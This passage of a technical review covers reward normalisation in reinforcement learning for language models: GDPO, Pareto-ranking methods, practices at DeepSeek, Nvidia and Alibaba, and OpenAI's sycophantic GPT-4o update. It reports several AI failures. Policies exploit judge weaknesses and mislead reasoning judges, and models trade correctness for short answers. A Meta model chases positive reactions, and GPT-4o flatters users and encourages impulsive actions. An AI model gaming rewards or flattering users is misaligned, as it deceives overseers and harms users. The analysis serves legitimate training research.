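Normalisation raises a further problem when an answer has several rewards, such as one for correctness and one for format. The usual approach is to add the rewards and standardise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with two answers and two yes-or-no criteria to show what this loses. In both cases below, the first answer meets neither criterion.

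| Second answer | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct format only | 0, 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Correct format and correct result | 0, 2 | −1, 1 | −2, 2 |

When the first of two answers meets neither criterion, GRPO gives the second the same advantage whether it meets one criterion or both. GDPO standardises each reward separately and then adds the results. When only the format differs, the correctness rewards are equal and contribute nothing, so the advantages are −1 and 1. When both differ, each reward contributes −1 and 1, so the advantages are −2 and 2. (The paper's numbers are 0.71 times as large because it uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.) GDPO then standardises the advantages across the whole batch so that their size doesn't grow with the number of criteria.

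Liu, Dong and colleagues also say that GDPO can give answers different advantages when every total is 1, but their example doesn't support this. If three answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 on one criterion and 0, 0, 1 on the other, the standardised values are 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 and −0.71, −0.71, 1.41. Each answer's two values add up to zero, so every advantage is zero, as in GRPO.

GDPO still divides by a standard deviation, but separately for each criterion. In a group of 16 answers, if only one meets a criterion, it gets a normalised score of 3.9 for that criterion, whereas if eight meet it, each gets 1. The weight of each criterion relative to the others therefore depends on how rarely the group meets it.

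The first training experiment taught models to call external tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The table shows averages over five runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Removing the division made format much worse here, probably because the correctness reward's range is six times as wide as the format reward's. With centring alone, differences in correctness dominate the updates. GRPO's division enlarges differences in format to a standard size when a group's answers are all equally correct, whereas GDPO does this in every group where the format varies. GDPO therefore changes how much each criterion counts as well as preserving distinctions between answers. A useful control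 would put both rewards on the same fixed scale before applying GRPO.

In maths, the researchers rewarded answers for being correct and for being at most 4,000 tokens long. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B had an accuracy of 29.8% on AIME competition problems, and 91.5% of its answers were too long. After training with GDPO, its accuracy was 29.4% and 6.5% of its answers were too long. After training with GRPO, its accuracy was 23.1% and 10.8% of its answers were too long.

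When incorrect answers could also earn the length reward, the models quickly learned to write short answers at the expense of correct ones, and lowering the reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely helped. The researchers then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With DeepSeek-R1-7B, this raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under the same rule, GRPO reached 53.3% accuracy, and 29.2% of its answers were too long.

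### Pareto rankings

All these methods set, explicitly or implicitly, how much of one criterion makes up for another. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses only comparisons that need no such trade-off. One answer is better than another, or *Pareto dominates* it, if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more.

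Suppose three programs have these results on three tests:

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| B | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| C | Pass | Fail | Fail |

A dominates C. B passes a test that the others fail, so it is neither better nor worse than either of them. A reward for passing every test would give all three the same score, and a reward for the share of tests passed would score A above B. The new method, POLPO, records only that A is better than C. Three full rankings are consistent with this: A-B-C, A-C-B and B-A-C. Training raises their total probability under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. In this example, B cancels out and the loss is the DPO loss for A against C.

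In a controlled test, a simple policy had to fill in a short program that prints particular words for multiples of two numbers. The program had to be right for every input from 1 to 60. The researchers did five runs for each of three pairs of numbers. POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a correct program in every run, after about 100,000 attempts. With 512,000 attempts, GRPO never reached 90% when rewarded only for fully correct programs, and reached it in seven of 15 runs when rewarded for the share of inputs the program got right.

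A high average can hide a missing requirement, as one of the failures shows. With the numbers 3 and 11, only the input 33 is a multiple of both. After 153,600 attempts, GRPO's programs handled 98% of inputs correctly on average but had only a 0.03% chance of being right on 33, compared with 99.3% for POLPO's. The same loss was less reliable when it ranked programs by their share of correct inputs, so POLPO's comparisons contributed to its success.

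POLPO also improved results on two sets of programming problems, where it was compared with GDPO and other methods. It may work less well with long rubrics, because one answer is less likely to dominate another. If each answer has an even chance of passing each check, independently of the others, one answer dominates the other in 59% of pairs with three checks, 11% with ten and fewer than 1% with 20. Real checks tend to be related, which makes dominance more common. But POLPO does not set priorities between criteria that conflict, as accuracy and brevity often do.

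### Does reliability explain the conflicts?

Li, Zhang and colleagues' rule that the division suits reliable rewards explains several of the conflicting results. Small gaps between a learned reward model's scores may be mostly error, and enlarging them did harm. A format check is exact, so even a small difference is real, and enlarging it taught the model a requirement it otherwise ignored. Right-or-wrong maths rewards are also exact, and the division either helped or made little difference when applied to them.

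The rule fails when outcomes depend on chance. Bereket and Leskovec's rewards measured exactly how good each prediction was given the outcome, but dividing by the standard deviation still ruined calibration. Calibration depended on the size of the differences, because a confident prediction should lose far more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right. Standardising the rewards separately for each outcome made the loss and the gain equal. A developer therefore needs to know both whether small differences are real and whether training depends on their size.

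Reliability doesn't explain why ranks did better in *GOPO* and worse in the image study, since both used learned reward models. Differences in update strength are at least as plausible an explanation. None of these experiments compares centring, standardisation and ranks with the same learned reward model and at the same distance from the reference model.

Reliability is also hard to measure in advance. If a judge samples its scores, scoring the same answer several times reveals its random error. A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so its errors can be found only by comparing it with people or another evaluator. These errors may also follow a pattern, like the preference for dark images. Removing the division can stop training from exaggerating small errors of this kind, but the policy still earns more reward by exploiting them.

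## What developers report using

Technical reports on released models show which signals and normalisations developers have chosen. These choices are not evidence of what works best, because a developer may choose a method for its cost or out of habit and seldom publishes a run with the alternative. DeepSeek and Nvidia, which release their models' weights, describe their methods in some detail.

For InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank four to nine answers to each prompt and trained a reward model on the pairs in each ranking. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta had people choose the better of two answers and grade how much better it was, then used the grades to set how far apart the reward model should score the two. DeepSeek and Nvidia have moved away from these older methods and, for open-ended requests, now use language models that reason before they judge.

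### Scores given in pairs

Nvidia's judge model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) is given two answers together. It writes out their strengths and weaknesses, scores each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and then gives a ranking from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

Nvidia trained this judge to match the scores in its data as well as their order. The judge loses one point of reward for every point of error in either score or the ranking. If the correct scores are 4 and 3, a judge that gives 5 and 1 loses three points even though it has the order right. *IRPM* and *PaTaRM* rewarded their judges only for the order.

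The judge's scores become rewards for the policy as follows:

1. Sample 16 answers to a prompt and arrange them in a circle.
2. Have the judge assess each answer together with the next one. This takes 16 judgments, while judging every pair would take 120.
3. If two answers get the same score, use the ranking $k$ to separate them, adding $3.5 - k$ to the first score and subtracting it from the second.
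4. Average the two scores that each answer has received.
5. Add a term that favours shorter answers.

Each answer comes first in one judgment and second in the other, so a fixed bonus for the first position would raise every reward equally, and centring would remove it. But each answer is compared with only two others, and its score may depend on how good they are. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of judge but compares all the pairs, which takes more compute, to get a cleaner signal.

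Step 3 rules out ties within a pair because the ranking has no middle value. Two answers that both score 4 end up at least one point apart, for example at 4.5 and 3.5. If the judge gives the pair a ranking of 1, they end up five points apart, more than the scores alone could separate them. A judge that scores consistently should rarely give equally scored answers that ranking, but the rule still turns slight preferences into differences of a full point.

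Nvidia added the length term because the policy's reasoning kept getting longer, although the judge saw only the final answers. An answer with both the shortest reasoning and the shortest final text gets one point more than an answer with the longest of each. It can get another point in bonuses if its quality score is in roughly the top fifth of the group. Nvidia reports that this cut verbosity by 30% without reducing accuracy.

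Later models kept this approach but changed the judge. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the judge follows written principles, which Nvidia used to guide the model's behaviour on topics such as safety and its own identity. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia built a larger judge because more capable policies had increasingly exploited weaknesses in the old one. Reasoning judges reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained. With several principles, the new judge scores both answers on each principle and then overall, but only the overall scores serve as rewards. The judge's reasoning, rather than a fixed formula, therefore determines how much each principle counts. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reuses this judge.

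### Rubrics and self-judging at DeepSeek

DeepSeek scores open-ended answers against criteria instead of against each other. In late 2024, its model was already giving itself feedback on open-ended questions, with several votes per judgment (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Taking the majority of six votes raised the model's accuracy as a judge on RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%.

A year later, in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company gave every general prompt its own rubric and used a generative reward model to apply it. For reasoning and agent tasks, it used programmed checks of the result, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language.

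*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the policy itself to judge answers to tasks that programs can't check. DeepSeek trains the same network to answer and to evaluate answers, using data built around rubrics. Song describes an earlier method, Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which the policy also scored its own answers. DeepSeek says that the model's reasoning ability makes its scoring robust and that the method needs few human annotations. That may be true, but DeepSeek's description includes no test against a separate judge. A policy that judges itself is also likely to miss the same errors when scoring answers as when writing them, and Liu, Yu and colleagues found that policies could learn to mislead even judges that reasoned.

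### Centring without the division

When DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024, the method subtracted the mean score from each score and divided the result by the standard deviation. DeepSeek-V3.2 still subtracts the mean but no longer divides by the standard deviation. DeepSeek gives no reason for the change alongside the new formula, and it keeps the length normalisation that Dr. GRPO removes.

The company also corrected the KL penalty, multiplying GRPO's penalty term by the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability when it was sampled. It says the old version could put extremely large weights on tokens that the policy made much less likely than the reference model did, which made training unstable. Vojnovic and Yun give another reason to make both changes, which together restore the usual exponential solution in their simplified setting.

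DeepSeek found that the best penalty strength varied by domain, and that mathematics could do better with a weak penalty or none.

V3.2 trained on reasoning, agent tasks and general requests in a single stage. Without the division, domains whose rewards vary more within each group have more influence on the updates, so the range of each reward partly determines how much each domain counts. DeepSeek names the rewards but doesn't give their weights.

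*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) also reports centring without the division, with no KL penalty at all. Its reward for tool use is mainly the share of required criteria that the model meets, but some violations override this. If the model causes a side effect that nobody requested, the reward becomes

$$R = 0.25\,c - 0.25$$

where $c$ is apparently the share of criteria met. A model that completes the whole task but causes such a side effect therefore earns 0, the same as one that achieves nothing and does no harm. Trying to reach the test environment's internal systems earns −0.25, whatever else the model achieves. Under a plain weighted sum, enough good work could make up for a violation.

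*Nemotron 3 Nano* names GRPO in its description of the algorithm but gives no formula for the advantage, which leaves it unclear whether Nvidia divides by the standard deviation. If it does, the division would magnify the small differences that come from the length term whenever the judge gives all 16 answers equal rewards.

Another difficulty is that a model can earn more partial credit without passing more tasks. In one part of the training for *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB*, the model practised with simulated external tools, which raised its benchmark result from 48 to 56. Further training kept improving its coverage scores, but not the official result, which counts only tasks that score above a threshold.

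### Combining models instead of rewards

In their 2026 models, DeepSeek and Nvidia avoid adding up every reward in one final training run. They train separate specialists, for example in mathematics, coding or chat, and then train one model to imitate them all. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the objective as minimising

$$\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the final model, $\pi_i$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The final model writes an answer, and the relevant specialist supplies the probability that it would have given each token. Training moves the final model's probabilities towards the specialist's. DeepSeek used more than ten specialists.

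This step needs neither scores nor a group of answers. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, Nvidia sampled one answer per prompt and found no benefit from sampling more. The choice of evaluator and normalisation still affects each specialist, but a coding reward with a wide range can no longer outweigh a chat reward with a narrow one.

Someone still has to decide how much an improvement in one domain is worth compared with another. DeepSeek says that the weights typically reflect each specialist's relative importance. People therefore set the exchange rates that Whitfill and Slocum asked about, although they set them for whole domains and not for single prompts.

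### Statistics fixed before training

Developers who do add rewards together have to put them on a common scale. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Alibaba did this for a model that answers medical questions. The team's rewards include Bradley–Terry reward models, rubrics, a fact-checker that looks up individual claims, and programmed format checks.

GDPO standardises each reward separately within every group. The Quark team instead calculates the statistics once:

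1. Before reinforcement learning starts, sample answers from the initial policy and score them with every reward.
2. Record the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each reward $k$.
3. Throughout training, replace each raw reward $r_k$ with $(r_k - \mu_k)/\sigma_k$, and limit the result to a fixed range, for example −5 to 5.
4. Multiply each result by a weight, add them up and give the total to GRPO.

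Xu and colleagues explain that the policy changes quickly early in training, and the mean and variance of its rewards change with it. Recalculating these statistics during training would therefore keep changing the target and could make training oscillate. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10% of answers pass a format check at the start. The table gives the difference in reward between passing and failing, before any limit applies.

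| Current pass rate | Fixed statistics | Recalculated statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 3.3 | 10.1 |

With recalculated statistics, passing the check counts most once the model has almost nothing left to learn from it. Fixed statistics keep the value of passing constant. They also use the same divisor for every prompt, so apart from the limits, they don't change how much one prompt counts compared with another. But if GRPO then divides the total by each group's standard deviation, it distorts the prompts' relative weights again.

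Fixed statistics also have a weakness. If only 1% of the initial policy's answers pass a check, the check's scores have a small standard deviation, so passing it adds about 10 to the normalised score throughout training. The limit of 5 roughly halves this.

The team's target still moves because the weights in step 4 change during training. A reward's weight rises when the policy falls short of a target score or when its average confidence on that reward is low, and falls when the reward largely duplicates others. These changes are deliberate, unlike those caused by a drifting standard deviation. An earlier scheme, which forced every reward to contribute equally, made training oscillate. When doctors reviewed answers to 100 hard questions, they found 9 severe errors under the new weights and 21 under the equal scheme. This is evidence about the weights, but it doesn't show whether fixed statistics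 work better than moving ones.

The team justified the rubric weights more directly, by comparing rubric scores with people's judgments of pairs. With equal weights, the rubric ranked about two pairs correctly for every one it got wrong. Doubling the weight of essential points and of penalties for pitfalls raised the ratio to about three to one.

The team also stretches the gaps between good answers. If an answer's rubric score is above the average for several strong models, the team multiplies the excess by a scaling factor. The transformation that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues proposed shrinks these gaps instead. Stretching makes sense only if the rubric can reliably tell very good answers apart.

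Quark's users also click "like" or "dislike". In a random sample, the team judged 96% of likes reasonable but only 76% of dislikes. Xu and colleagues also cite an experiment at Meta in which a model trained to attract positive reactions began saying "Bye!" up to four times as often. They therefore convert the clicks into comparisons. A judge identifies a strength or fault in an answer, a language model rewrites the answer to remove the strength or fix the fault, and the team trains a Bradley–Terry reward model on the resulting pairs.

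Adding this reward still lowered the model's honesty score from 0.830 to 0.779, only just above the 0.770 it had before reinforcement learning, and its comprehensiveness score from 0.225 to 0.206. Answers also became shorter. In a test with real users, the share of answers read to the end, or a similar measure of completion, was 70.2%, compared with 64.0% for a baseline.

### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

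A much more widely used model had a similar problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28.

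The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

A new reward can weaken an old one even if nobody lowers the old one's weight. Suppose two rewards are uncorrelated and have the same standard deviation. Their sum has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, so after standardisation a given difference in the original reward produces 71% of its former advantage. If the new reward also favours answers that the old one penalises, the two partly cancel and the policy may change direction. In the OpenAI episode, signals that looked useful separately did harm in combination, but OpenAI doesn't say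 whether this mechanism was involved.

OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much of the harm came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy and that memory sometimes made it worse. Separating these causes would require retraining the model with one change at a time, and OpenAI reports no such test.

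The episode also doesn't show that comparisons are safer than thumbs ratings, because people who enjoy flattery can reward it in either format. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. In tests of this kind, OpenAI tracks side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs ratings and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

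### What closed laboratories don't disclose

OpenAI says that the choice of reward signals and their relative weights shape a model's behaviour, but it doesn't identify the primary signal. It says it rates answers and makes higher-rated ones more likely, but it doesn't say whether the ratings come from single scores or comparisons, how it rescales them or what the weights are. Outsiders therefore can't check whether GPT-4o's primary signal lost influence through its weight, rescaling or a change in the data. Anthropic and Google don't publish these details in full for their leading models either.
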